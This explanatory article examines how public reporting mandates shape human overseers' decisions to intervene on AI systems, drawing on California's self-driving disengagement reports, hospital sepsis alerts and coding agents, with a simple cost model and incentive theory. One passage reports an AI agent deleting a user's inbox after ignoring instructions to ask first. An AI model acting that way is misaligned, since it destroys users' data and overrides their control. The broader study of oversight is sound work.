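# How public reporting mandates change when human overseers intervene on AI systems

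## Human overseers, interventions and reporting duties

Companies that test self-driving cars on public roads usually put a test driver behind the wheel to take over when something looks wrong. On 1 March 2018, a test driver for Uber took over on a street in California. Uber had to report the takeover to the state, and gave the cause as "Precautionary Takeover or Operator Discretion", which doesn't indicate what the driver saw. *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (Zhang, Yang and Zhou, 2021) includes the entry in a sample drawn from seven years of such filings.

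A driver overseeing an automated car may have only a second or two to decide whether to take over. If the car takes a junction a little fast, the driver may feel uneasy without being able to point to a fault. The driver also knows that the takeover may appear in a public report. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024) lists the fields on California's form, which include the company, the date and the vehicle's identification number. The form does not include the driver's name, but an employer could easily work out who was driving.

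A driver who knows that takeovers must be reported may be slower to take the wheel, and the company may write up the event differently afterwards. Both concerns arise wherever a person supervises an AI system under a *reporting mandate*, a legal or regulatory duty to report specified events to an authority or to the public. If every takeover counts against the company, the people best placed to prevent an accident may learn to wait before intervening.

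### Who steps in, and when

An *overseer* is the person who watches an AI system at work and can stop, correct or override it. The *operator* is the organisation that runs the system, employs or directs the overseer and files the reports. In the California case, the overseer was the test driver and the operator was Uber, although Uber's entry used "operator" for the driver, as much of the transport industry does. In a hospital that uses software to flag patients at risk, a nurse or doctor is the overseer and the hospital is the operator. The roles are less fixed for AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on a computer by editing files, running commands or sending mail. A software developer may oversee an agent on behalf of an employer, while someone who runs one at home is both overseer and operator.

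The law increasingly requires human overseers. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point to the European Union's AI Act, which requires humans to oversee high-risk systems. They stress that oversight has to be deliberate, meaning that someone must be assigned the job and have the training and authority to act. In their account, whether that person acts depends partly on willingness, which includes tolerance for risk and a sense of responsibility, and partly on the downsides of intervening, including harm to reputation. A reporting mandate can affect both this willingness and these downsides.

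An *intervention* is any act by which an overseer stops, corrects or overrides the system. For example, a test driver may brake, or a radiologist may rewrite a wrong finding in a report that an AI tool drafted. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, described running to her computer to stop an agent that was deleting her inbox and had ignored instructions to ask first (Goldman, 2026).

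Yue could see the damage as it happened, but a *precautionary intervention* is made on suspicion, before anyone has confirmed a failure. In 2023, six bus drivers supervising a self-driving minibus in Oxfordshire were told "if in doubt, take back control", for instance on seeing a loose dog. Flower, Calvert and Parkhurst (2024) interviewed all six for *Experiences of the Safety Operator Role in the MultiCAV Project*. People who use Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, do something similar. As they gain experience, they approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often when something seems unusual, according to an Anthropic study that Digital Watch summarised in *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*.

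Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* recounts how software at a Nevada hospital flagged an elderly woman for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The nurse in charge told a colleague, Adam Hart, to start intravenous fluids. Hart refused because he had noticed a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were not keeping up, and he feared the fluid would end up in her lungs. A physician who overheard the argument ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead.

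A *missed intervention* occurs when the overseer should have stepped in, given the information available at the time, and did not. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had registered the pedestrian six seconds before the crash, Automotive Testing Technology International reported, and the test driver did not intervene. That counts as a missed intervention if an attentive driver would have seen the danger in time. With AI agents, the usual cause is boredom. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users who must approve every command stop paying close attention and can then approve a destructive one.

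Some cases are harder to classify. Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis in California, doubted a sepsis alert but drew the patient's blood anyway. She said that overriding the software needed a physician's approval and that she could face discipline if she was wrong, according to *Nurses vs. AI* in Becker's Hospital Review. The hospital disputes this, saying that its protocols are recommendations and that nurses do not face discipline for an override unless it blatantly breaches standards of care. The blood test came back negative, but that alone does not show she should have refused to do it, since sensible tests often come back negative.

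### What a rule can ask for

A mandate can require reports of harm that occurred, of a failure of the system, or of an intervention by a human. These often occur separately. If a car's camera dies and the car pulls over safely by itself, there is a failure but no harm or intervention. If a drunk driver hits a self-driving car that is waiting at a red light, there is harm without any failure of the system. A nervous test driver can also take over from a car that was working perfectly. The Tempe crash killed someone and involved no intervention, so a tally of interventions alone would have omitted it and made the operator's record look better than if the driver had intervened.

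In April 2026, California adopted rules that require companies to report a car's system failures instead of human interventions. The old reports covered even "precautionary or routine interventions" and gave no meaningful insight into safety, according to the *Final Statement of Reasons* from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. If a driver takes over at a junction because they feel uneasy, the intervention would now generally go unreported unless the company decides that the car malfunctioned.

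The other choice is who gets to read the report. If an operator reports in confidence, only the regulator reads it, and can ask what happened and why, though a regulator that also grants permits can still harm the operator. A published report also reaches customers, investors, rivals, journalists and lawyers, and most of them will look at the headline number first. The California DMV, in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), warned that its annual reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The campaign group Consumer Watchdog compared the companies anyway, in *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go...*. It calculated that Nuro's cars averaged 646 miles per takeover, against 19,234 for Waymo's and 60,682 for Zoox's, and called the prospect of Nuro's technology in Uber's robotaxis frightening.

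A gap that wide may well reflect real differences between the cars, but it may also reflect differences in what companies report. Khan and colleagues found that, in reports from earlier years, each company defined a reportable takeover differently. Nuro's average also gets worse when a driver takes the wheel early, regardless of what the car would have done.

### Harm that never happened

Because the patient in Nevada never received the fluids, no one can know whether they would have filled her lungs. The title of the AI Incident Database's 2026 record of *AI enters the exam room* describes the case as "Averted by Clinician Intervention", but also qualifies the account with "Purportedly", "Reportedly" and "Potentially".

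It is nearly always hard to show that a successful intervention was necessary, because the overseer stepped in before events could show whether harm would follow. A takeover that saved a life and one that achieved nothing can leave identical log entries, so anyone who reads the log a month later can call either one unnecessary.

At first, the Oxfordshire drivers grabbed the wheel whenever the bus edged too close to the kerb. One driver told Flower and colleagues that the bus never hit the kerb in autonomous mode, but "maybe we didn't give it the chance". In the last week of the first service he left the controls alone, and the bus still did not touch the kerb, which suggests the earlier takeovers were overcautious. But on a longer route that summer, a driver held back at a roundabout because the bus usually corrected itself, and it went up on the kerb.

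According to Khan and colleagues, Waymo tries to recover the missing evidence by simulating what would have happened if the driver had not taken over. It disregards a takeover if nothing bad would have happened without it. This is probably the most direct check available, though a nurse at a bedside has no such tool. The simulation should work best when the next few seconds follow from speed and steering angle. Waymo still has to guess what the cyclist would have done, and it benefits from a low count.

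Even a perfect simulation of what would have happened without a takeover would not show whether the driver was right to take over. Suppose a car approaches a crossing with a one-in-fifty chance of hitting somebody. The driver is right to take over every time, even though on average forty-nine of every fifty takeovers in that situation prevent nothing.

### Why people want the reports

Disclosure is still worth demanding because pedestrians and patients carry much of the risk, often without having agreed to it or knowing that a machine is involved. Consumer Watchdog's *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel* praised California for posting the takeover reports, which it described as the only way for the public to learn what happens when "companies use public roads as their laboratories".

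Operators also know far more than their regulators, because they hold the logs and employ the people who were in the car. Regulators mostly see what operators give them. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in self-driving car safety, told Congress in 2023 that manufacturers should have to be transparent about crash data and "other incidents". His wording doesn't make clear whether a takeover counts as an incident.

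Interventions also give regulators evidence sooner than crashes do. Serious crashes are too rare to reveal much about the safety of a small fleet. Consumer Watchdog's comparison cites an estimate by the research organisation RAND that self-driving cars would need to cover hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes billions, to demonstrate their safety in terms of deaths and injuries. Waymo, which drove the furthest of the three companies compared, logged about 3.3 million test miles in California in the year. A regulator who relied on serious crashes would wait a long time for enough data, and all of it would come from crashes that hurt people. Dozens or hundreds of interventions occur before then.

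Flower and colleagues record no safety incident or near miss on either Oxfordshire bus route, so a report limited to harm would have been blank. But the drivers noticed a bus running too close to kerbs, braking harshly at one entrance and creeping forward at a T-junction. They felt that the technology improved partly because of the issues they raised. This is a good argument for recording interventions and passing them to engineers, but a weaker one for publishing them, because the engineers were often on the bus and could learn of problems directly.

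### Four responses to a mandate

What lawmakers hope for is *better systems*. The operator studies its interventions and repairs what they expose, and overseers have less to do.

The count can also fall through *suppression*, where overseers intervene less often because their interventions will be reported. Even without an order, a driver who has sat through a meeting about last quarter's figures may wait half a second longer before intervening.

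In *relabelling*, the driver's behaviour doesn't change, but the operator records the event in a category that is exempt from the reporting duty or looks less serious. Legitimate categories make this easier. The Oxfordshire drivers did sometimes take over to spare passengers a sharp stop or to keep to the timetable, and a company with a category for comfort can also use it to record a takeover made for safety.

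*Defensive intervention*, in which the overseer steps in mainly to avoid blame for doing nothing, has the opposite effect. It is probably more common where a missed intervention leads to headlines or a lawsuit, and it raises the number of interventions without making anyone much safer.

All four can happen in the same company in the same year, which makes the published number hard to interpret. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also points out that takeovers may become rarer as drivers come to trust a car, even if the car has not changed. In Oxfordshire, safety takeovers became less frequent as trust grew and the bus improved, and interviews cannot separate the two causes. Companies can also press drivers not to intervene, even without public reporting. The Drive reported that supervisors on a Tesla programme called Project Rodeo told test drivers they had taken over too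 soon, because the company wanted data on what the car would do next. A drop in interventions after a mandate takes effect therefore proves little until somebody checks it against crashes, raw vehicle logs or another record that the operator did not write.

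## How a published count changes the decision to step in

An overseer who senses trouble can step in or wait. Stepping in always causes some loss, such as a jolt to passengers or an hour of a coding agent's work. Waiting causes a loss only if the harm occurs, but that loss may be large. If *c* is the loss from stepping in, *L* is the loss if the harm occurs, and *p* is the probability of harm if nobody steps in, then the expected loss from waiting is *p* × *L*. Stepping in is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *c*/*L*. That ratio is the *intervention threshold*, the probability of harm above which an overseer steps in.

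Now suppose that every intervention goes into a report and counts against the overseer. This adds a cost, *r*, to each one, and the threshold rises to (c + r)/L. There may also be a penalty, *q*, for an overseer who did nothing before harm occurred, such as dismissal or a lawsuit. That raises the expected cost of waiting to p × (L + q), so the full formula is:

threshold = (c + r) / (L + q)

Drivers don't do this arithmetic at a junction, but the formula shows the direction and rough size of each pressure's effect. It also makes two assumptions that favor the overseer, that stepping in always prevents the harm and that a driver cares about a stranger's injury as much as society does. If either is false, the threshold is too high even before a count is published.

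### An illustration with 1,000 alarms

In this invented example, a system has L = 100 and c = 5. Its overseers face 1,000 alarms a year, or moments when something seems wrong, and the probability of harm is spread evenly across them from 0 to 0.2. Without penalties, the threshold for stepping in is 5/100, or 0.05. Three quarters of the alarms have a probability of harm above that, so overseers step in 750 times a year. The 250 alarms they leave alone have an average probability of harm of 0.025, which gives 6.25 expected harmful events.

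A reporting penalty of r = 5 doubles the threshold for stepping in to 0.10. Overseers now step in 500 times a year instead of 750, so the published count improves by a third. But the 250 alarms they no longer act on have an average probability of harm of 0.075, which raises the expected number of harmful events by 18.75, from 6.25 to 25. The additional events cost 1,875, while the skipped interventions save 1,250.

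A penalty of r = 5 does a lot of damage, even though it is small compared with a loss of 100, because it adds to c, the burden of stepping in, which is usually small.

After the penalty, overseers stop acting on weaker suspicions, which raises the share of interventions that prevent a harmful event from 12.5% to 15%. Even a more careful reader of the record would mistake this increase for better discernment. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies two relevant terms from psychology to people working with AI. *Sensitivity* is how well a person tells a real signal from noise, and the *criterion* is how much evidence the person wants before acting. A reporting penalty changes the criterion but not sensitivity.

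A penalty q for harm after inaction can undo the damage. With q = 100 and r = 5, the threshold is 10/200, which returns it to 0.05. But the two penalties cancel only when r/c equals q/L, and nobody sets them together. If q rises to 300, the threshold drops to 0.025 and overseers step in 875 times. The 125 interventions beyond the original 750 cost 625 but prevent only about 469 worth of harm. These are defensive interventions, like the tests doctors order mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

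The two penalties also differ in how often they apply. The overseer incurs r after every intervention, perhaps several times a week, but incurs q only if harm follows and someone traces it to the decision to wait. If one in ten wrong decisions to wait is penalized, a q that seems large enough may do little to offset a small r that overseers incur every week.

### Who bears the cost of an intervention

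The operator usually has the duty to report, so the penalty r falls first on the firm, for example as a bad place in a newspaper's ranking or awkward questions from investors. Managers then pass this pressure on, through ordinary supervision, to the overseer in the driver's seat, who may never read the report.

A published count can put pressure on overseers through targets. A manager who has promised no more than 500 interventions in a year may not care about the 200th but will care a good deal about the 499th, so the threshold for stepping in can rise as the year goes on. Performance reviews can also add pressure, even when the manager only asks a driver to talk through last month's takeovers. Most bluntly, a manager can tell drivers to let the car finish what it is doing, much as Tesla's supervisors reportedly wanted on Project Rodeo. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026)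 treats freedom from this pressure as part of an overseer's authority, so overriding the system must not harm the overseer's career "under a throughput metric".

A firm that added up all its costs over ten years, including the cost of crashes, probably wouldn't let this happen. But the count is published every year and serious harm happens unpredictably, so a manager who spends two years in the job may see two reports and no crash.

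A reported count can also change people's decisions when it doesn't affect their pay. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025), 220 people sorted blurred pictures into categories and were then offered an AI's answer, which they could adopt in place of their own. All of them later joined a short video call to learn whether they had won a bonus, which depended only on accuracy. Half knew in advance that the caller, a stranger, would also review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare it with the average. That group switched 4.5 percentage points less often, and its accuracy was 2.7 points lower.

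It is less clear whether the result carries over to test drivers. The participants may have reduced the number that somebody was going to look at, in which case a mandate that counts interventions should produce fewer of them. Or they may have been embarrassed to rely on a machine, in which case scrutiny would make people override machines more. Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, models a version of the second possibility. Skilled workers in the model know better than the algorithm, and unskilled workers know less. If only skilled workers overrode it, an override would prove skill, so everyone would want to override. Unskilled workers therefore override it some of the time, although their employer would be better off if they didn't.

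In the formula, r is then negative. A negative value seems plausible for a radiologist whose value lies in catching what the software missed, but much less plausible for a test driver whose employer is trying to show that the car no longer needs a driver.

### What the theory of incentives adds

Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more heavily people rely on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the number, and the more the number distorts the activity it was meant to track. The first effect corresponds to relabelling and the second to suppression. Campbell offered the law as a pessimistic generalisation from mostly anecdotal evidence. It does not predict when the distortion will be large or small, which economists have tried to explain.

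Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a worker with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. In one case, a builder is remodelling a house. The owner can check whether the work finishes on time but cannot measure care and attention to detail, and the job is worthless without them. The builder has limited attention and can shift it freely between punctuality and care. Any bonus for punctuality would draw all of that attention to punctuality, so the best contract pays a flat fee, even if the builder doesn't mind financial risk. This result assumes the builder will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, which is a fair assumption about most overseers.

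Nobody measures judgement, the vital task in AI oversight, so the obvious lesson is to keep the intervention count out of overseers' pay. But Holmstrom and Milgrom's model fits AI oversight imperfectly. A builder has to work to finish on time, whereas an overseer can lower the count by doing nothing. In their model, one employer also controls both what is measured and how it is paid. Under a mandate, lawmakers decide what to count and the firm sets the pay. The firm can keep the count from affecting its drivers' pay, but it can't control how investors react to it.

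But they also show that rewarding the measured task helps with both tasks if effort on it makes the unmeasured one easier. A firm that studies its takeovers to reduce them might well end up with drivers who recognise danger more quickly.

Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, asks whether it helps to see what an expert did as well as how things turned out, which is closer to the question a lawmaker faces. In the model, an expert receives a private hint about which of two actions will prove right, then chooses one. Neither the expert nor the employer knows whether the expert is any good, and the expert cares only about seeming good. If the employer sees only the outcome, the expert should follow the hint, because being right is the only way to impress the employer.

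When the employer can see the expert's action as well as its result, one choice may make the expert look cleverer than the other. In Prat's example, two states of the world, 1 and 0, are equally likely, and each expert gets a hint about which one holds. A good expert's hint is always right in state 1 but no better than a guess in state 0, while a bad expert's hint is no better than a guess in either. Half of all experts are good. If experts followed their hints, an employer who saw one choose 1 would put the chance that the expert is good at two thirds if the choice proved right and a half if it proved wrong. For an expert who chose 0, the chance would be a half if right and zero if wrong. Choosing 1 never looks worse, so an expert whose hint points to 0 is tempted to choose 1 anyway. The hints then go unused, and decisions are right half the time, compared with five eighths of the time when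 the employer cannot see the action.

A company might believe that the best test drivers know when a car will cope without them. Leaving the car alone then looks like expertise, and a driver with a bad feeling has a reason not to act on it. If the company instead admired drivers for spotting danger, the same logic would produce too many takeovers. Prat's theory predicts that drivers will conform to what the company expects of a good driver, and ranking companies by who intervenes least pushes that expectation toward fewer takeovers.

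Prat finds that disclosing an expert's actions does harm only when one choice suggests much higher ability than the other. Otherwise, it helps the employer pick out good experts. Disclosure is also safer when people can reliably see the consequences, because "conformism is deterred only by the fear of failure". AI oversight differs from Prat's main model, in which the employer always learns which action was right. After a takeover, usually nobody learns this, and a driver who should have taken over but didn't will usually appear to have been right.

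The model also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, but killing a pedestrian is far worse than braking needlessly. Fox and Van Weelden (2012) show in *Costly transparency* that when one mistake is worse than the other, even publishing consequences can do harm, because it draws experts towards whichever action is most likely to prove right. At the one-in-fifty crossing described earlier, that action is to wait. They also find that when one state of the world is far more likely than the other, it is never best to observe both the action and its consequences. Most moments of supervised driving are safe, so this finding raises doubts about any rule that requires both.

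While the expert in Prat's model worries about seeming ordinary, the officials in Leaver's (2007) *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* worry about complaints. A regulator must decide whether to be tough or generous with an electricity company. The right choice depends on the company's costs, which only the company knows for certain. The regulator wants to decide well and to have a good professional reputation. The company makes it known that it will publicise a mistaken tough decision but keep quiet about a generous one. If regulators care enough about their reputation, able ones still follow their evidence, but less able ones are sometimes generous when the evidence points to toughness, because nobody will check whether a generous decision was right.

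Leaver tested the idea on American state commissions that regulate electricity prices. Commissioners with longer terms should worry less about their next job and so be more willing to make the tough choice of opening a price review when a company's costs are falling. The data fit this prediction, and each extra year in the term of office was associated with savings of roughly $20 a year for an average household. The rival theory, that companies buy regulators' favour more easily over long terms, predicted the opposite. The results support the model's main implication, though term length is only an indirect measure of worry about reputation.

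A mandate that lists every intervention but no missed ones creates the same one-sided exposure. But two of Leaver's assumptions fit AI oversight badly. Leaver assumes that the electricity company can prove a tough decision was wrong, but critics of a takeover rarely can, and they may complain just as loudly when it was justified. Leaver also assumes that a regulator's mistaken generosity stays hidden, but an overseer's mistaken inaction occasionally ends in a widely publicized crash. The prediction about ability may still hold despite these differences. If it does, the overseers who trust their own judgement least, including new ones, will be the first to hold back.

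Publishing a count probably affects precautionary interventions the most. *The wrong kind of information* (Kuvalekar, Ramos and Schneider, 2023) studies well-meaning professionals who could be punished if a decision turns out badly. A court can examine test results but not a doctor's impression of the patient, so the doctor gives too much weight to the results and too little to the impression. Similarly, a test driver who brakes because of a warning light can point to the light afterwards, but one who brakes because a cyclist looked unsteady has no evidence to show. This makes r larger for the interventions that depend most on having a human there.

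### When a falling count is good news

The count can also fall because the operator has repaired the system, as lawmakers hope. *Wink* (2026) describes software that detects when a coding agent is going wrong and steers it back on course. In a live trial that compared engineers' sessions with and without the software, it cut engineers' interventions per session by 4.2%. The agent's failed tool calls, such as commands that returned an error, fell by a similar proportion. The two groups worked at the same time, so a change in reporting pressure could not explain the difference.

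A published total comes with no such comparison. In the invented system, a reporting penalty brought the count down from 750 to 500. At least two kinds of repair would have produced the same figure:

| What changed | Interventions | Expected harmful events | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 750 | 6.25 | 4,375 |
| Reporting penalty of 5 | 500 | 25 | 5,000 |
| Repair removes a third of alarms | 500 | 4.2 | 2,917 |
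| Repair halves the danger of every alarm | 500 | 12.5 | 3,750 |

The total cost includes interventions and harm but not the penalty itself. In the last row, overseers are right to leave more alarms alone because the system has become safer, yet harmful events double because they step in less often. A rise in crashes after a mandate is therefore a warning sign but not proof of suppression.

Repair and suppression can both lower the published count, but they differ in how overseers respond to equal danger. After a repair, alarms become rarer or milder, but overseers still respond to an alarm with a 7% chance of harm. Under suppression, they no longer respond to it. To tell the two apart, an investigator needs the raw log of every alarm, including those nobody acted on, and an estimate of the danger that doesn't come from the operator. The investigator also needs to know how much the system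 was used, since a company can halve its interventions by halving its mileage.

The timing of a drop in interventions is a clue that is easier to obtain. If engineers repaired a fault, interventions should fall from the date of the software update, and mainly for that fault. If overseers are suppressing interventions, the drop should follow the reporting calendar or a new target, and precautionary interventions should fall most. Comparing the same software over the same months in places with and without a mandate would give better evidence. It would also help test a third explanation, that overseers get worse at the job. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that supervising an agent erodes the abilities that supervision requires, which would lower the count with or without a report.

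An operator could test overseers directly by planting faults. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) proposes exams in which candidates check AI-assisted work that contains both known errors and statements that are surprising but true. Scoring only the errors they catch "rewards suspicion", so the exam also counts the true statements they wrongly change. The operator could run a similar test in a driving simulator before and after a mandate takes effect. If drivers began to miss more real hazards but also took over less often without need, they would be requiring more evidence before stepping in. An overall accuracy score could hide this change. In the experiment reported in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, two designs of AI assistant left people about equally accurate, but one lowered the amount of evidence they required.

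A published count is useful only if the definition of an intervention stays fixed. *SWE-chat* (2026) examined logs of people using coding agents and found that users interrupted the agent at a rate of 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the coding they left to it. When objections made after the agent finished are also counted, users pushed back or interrupted on 50.2% of prompts. A company that switched from the broader measure to the narrower one could report a roughly tenfold improvement without changing its system, and the opposite switch would make its system look much worse.

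## Self-driving test reports in California

For more than a decade, California required companies that tested self-driving cars on its roads to report their *disengagements*, or switches from automated to manual driving. The requirement began with the state's first testing rules, which the Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in 2014. Under those rules, a company needed $5 million in insurance and could register ten cars and twenty drivers for $150 (Autoblog, 2014). At the peak, 58 companies held permits to test with a driver, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). By June 2026 the number had fallen to 36, and the state had just abolished the reporting requirement.

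### What section 227.50 required

Section 227.50 of the state's motor vehicle regulations required companies to report disengagements, which it defined more narrowly than everyday usage does. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a company had to report a switch to manual driving when "a failure of the autonomous technology is detected" or when "the safe operation ..." the test driver to switch the system off and "take immediate manual control". For a car without a driver, the company had to report a deactivation if the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required it.

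Each annual report covered 1 December to 30 November. For every disengagement, the company reported the type of road, whether a driver was on board, and whether the car, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had initiated it. The company also described the cause in language a non-technical person could follow. A separate table listed the miles each car had driven in autonomous mode each month.

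Each company had to decide for itself when safe operation "requires" a takeover, because the regulation did not say whether to judge this by what the driver knew at the time or by what happened next. Suppose a driver sees a cyclist wobble and takes the wheel, and the cyclist rides on safely. The takeover was required given what the driver knew, but not given the outcome. A company that judged by what the driver knew would report most of its precautionary interventions, and one that judged by the outcome would report very few.

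Companies sent the reports to the department, which chose to post them online although Section 227.50 did not require anyone to publish them. San Francisco's transit agency, the SFMTA (2025), called this the department's "past practice" and asked it to continue so that independent researchers could study the data.

### From annual filing to league table

The first reports came out in January 2016. Google, whose car project later became Waymo, listed 341 disengagements in about 424,000 miles. Each winter, journalists divided miles by disengagements to rank the companies. For 2018, Waymo ranked first with about 11,000 miles per disengagement, while Apple averaged 1.1 miles and Uber 0.4.

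A year later, the Chinese company Baidu reported a higher average than Waymo, with six disengagements in about 108,300 miles, or one every 18,050 miles, compared with one every 13,200 or so for Waymo. Baidu's average the year before had been about 200 miles. Some of the improvement may have been real, but six disengagements are too few to rank the companies. If Baidu's cars disengaged at random at a steady rate, the 95% confidence interval for its true average runs from about 8,300 to 49,000 miles. Waymo's average falls well inside that range.

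Companies also chose where to test. In a January 2020 essay called *The Disengagement Myth*, Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of General Motors' self-driving subsidiary Cruise, pointed out that a suburban road is much easier to drive than a crowded city street. He criticized the metric even though Cruise was about to report a good result, more than 12,000 miles per disengagement. Waymo also criticized the metric that winter.

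The AAA motoring clubs asked the state to give companies more guidance so that their reports of disengagements and crashes would be more specific and consistent. The California DMV recorded this request during an earlier revision of its rules.

### What the companies counted

Google reported in its first filing that its cars switched in and out of autonomous mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons. Google told its drivers to take over if they had any doubt, but it did not consider all of those takeovers necessary for safe operation. Its engineers sorted them by replaying events in a simulator to see what the car would have done if the driver had not taken over. The filing included 69 safety takeovers by drivers, and the simulations predicted that the car would have touched another object in 13 of them. Waymo continued to use simulations to filter its takeovers.

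That practice lowers the count, but it also protects cautious drivers. If a driver brakes on a hunch and a simulation later shows no fault in the car, the takeover doesn't count against the company, so false alarms have almost no effect on its report. Only takeovers that prevented a problem still count. This makes sense if the purpose is to measure the car's faults and the company's simulations are reliable.

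In an April 2017 letter to the department, Apple asked for a similar exclusion in the rule itself. It proposed that companies report only the disengagements needed to prevent a crash or a traffic violation and leave out "discretionary decisions" by the test driver, which would have removed most precautionary interventions. Apple argued that the public needed easily understood data, which the existing reports didn't provide. The department did not change the definition.

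Apple then narrowed its own count. Until June 2018 it logged nearly every switch to manual driving, whether the driver or the software made it, and accumulated tens of thousands. From July it counted only "important disengagements", meaning those that might have led to a safety problem or a breach of traffic law. It reported 28 of these in 56,135 miles, or about one every 2,000 miles. A few months earlier, it had been logging more than one per mile under the broader method. The new definition could account for nearly all of the difference, though Apple's cars may well have improved in 2018 too.

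Cruise, which later lost its driverless permit over its account of a 2023 crash, used the term "reportable" disengagements for only some of the times its drivers took the wheel. The term was reasonable, since section 227.50 never covered every takeover. But the public saw only the reportable ones and couldn't tell how many others there had been or why Cruise had excluded them.

Some omissions are harder to explain as differences in definition. Researchers who compared California's crash reports with companies' annual disengagement reports found disengagements in the crash reports that were missing from the annual ones. A few of these omissions may have been innocent, because most crashes involving self-driving cars in the state from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions, and a driver who grabs the wheel as another car hits theirs from behind isn't necessarily correcting the system. Still,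 a company would struggle to describe many takeovers around a crash as routine. The comparison can only reveal omissions where a crash report exists, so it can't be used to estimate how many uneventful takeovers went unreported.

### Whether drivers held back

These practices all concern what companies recorded after a takeover. Critics also made the more serious charge that the metric discouraged drivers from taking over at all.

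Philip Koopman, an engineer who testified to Congress about crash data, has argued that a test programme is only as safe as the driver's supervision of the car. Drivers should therefore take over whenever they are in doubt, but a company that wants to report few takeovers has a reason to want drivers to hold back. Brad Templeton, who advised Google's car project in its early years, has made much the same argument, and favours letting drivers intervene freely, then using simulation to find out which interventions mattered.

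Robbie Miller, a former operations manager in Uber's self-driving unit, has also warned that the metric discourages takeovers. A few days before the fatal crash in Tempe, he emailed Uber executives to complain about poorly trained drivers and about cars being damaged nearly every other day in February 2018. The email is good evidence of weak safety management at Uber, but it doesn't show that California's reports made drivers delay taking over.

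No published study appears to have measured whether the reports led test drivers in California to take over later or less often. The argument that they did is based on the incentive and on testimony from people who know the industry. That is enough to take the risk seriously, but not to say how large the effect was.

A federal study of the filings found that drivers initiated 86% of disengagements, some of them out of caution, so the reporting requirement did not end precautionary interventions. Uber, for example, reported a "Precautionary Takeover or Operator Discretion" in March 2018. But the 86% covers only the disengagements that companies chose to file. If they mostly left out harmless takeovers by drivers, the true share was higher. Neither figure would measure how many more times drivers would have intervened without the reporting requirement.

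The pressure probably varied between companies. One more disengagement would have cut Baidu's average from 18,050 miles per disengagement to about 15,500, a drop of a seventh. For Waymo, which reported 110 disengagements that year, one more would have changed the average by less than 1%. Apple had more than one disengagement per mile, so another would have made almost no difference. Companies near the top of the table with few disengagements had the most to lose from each new one, unless they could discard the event afterwards.

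Uber's programme in Arizona shows that a company can create this pressure without any mandate. In March 2018 The New York Times reported, citing internal documents, that Uber was struggling to meet a target of 13 miles per intervention there. Arizona did not require disengagement reports, so the pressure came from the company's own goal. Abolishing public reports would not remove such a target. California's reports may still have had some influence in Arizona, because they provided a standard of comparison. The newspaper compared Uber's 13 miles with the roughly 5,600 that Waymo had reported in California, and Uber's managers could do the same.

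Federal investigators found that the driver involved in the death in Tempe had been looking at a mobile phone. That is a different failure from seeing a danger and hesitating, so the target should not be blamed for the death. The target does show that a company may start grading the results of its drivers' judgement while knowing little about that judgement.

### How the state changed its mind

The department at first planned to collect more of this data. Its 2024 draft rules would have required disengagement reports monthly instead of yearly, a change the SFMTA (2024) welcomed. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024), which represents carmakers, objected that the data would be burdensome to supply and doubted that disengagements were a valid way to assess safety.

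A bill the California Legislature passed that session would have required reports of collisions and disengagements from cars in commercial service as well as those on test, but the governor vetoed it. Companies with a deployment permit therefore never had to report disengagements under that permit, which left a large gap in the record. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly. All companies together logged about 9 million test miles in the last year of the reports, nearly half of them with no driver on board.

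In December 2025 the California DMV dropped disengagement reporting altogether. Its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* cited commenters who feared "overreporting of routine, non-safety deactivations" and wanted companies to report system failures instead. The final rules were approved on 28 April 2026. In explaining them, the DMV described the industry as "collectively opposed" to expanding disengagement reports and accepted the industry's argument that other measures were more closely linked to safety. It said the new data would reflect "actual performance issues rather than operational decisions or conservative safety practices".

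This concedes an important part of the critics' case, since it doesn't count a cautious takeover against the car. But the department gave irrelevant data and the burden on companies as its reasons for replacing the section. It did not cite a finding that drivers had held back from taking over.

The department also described the old rule as broader than it was, saying that section 227.50 had required companies to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode". The regulation's text covered only detected failures and takeovers that safe operation required. Companies did not have to report a driver switching the system off at the end of a shift or taking over to give a passenger a smoother ride. Whether they had to report a precautionary takeover depended on how they read "requires". Apple's early filings fit the department's description, but Waymo's do not. Some of the overreporting that the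 department wanted to cure therefore came from how companies had applied the rule, and a clearer definition might have fixed it.

### What companies must report now

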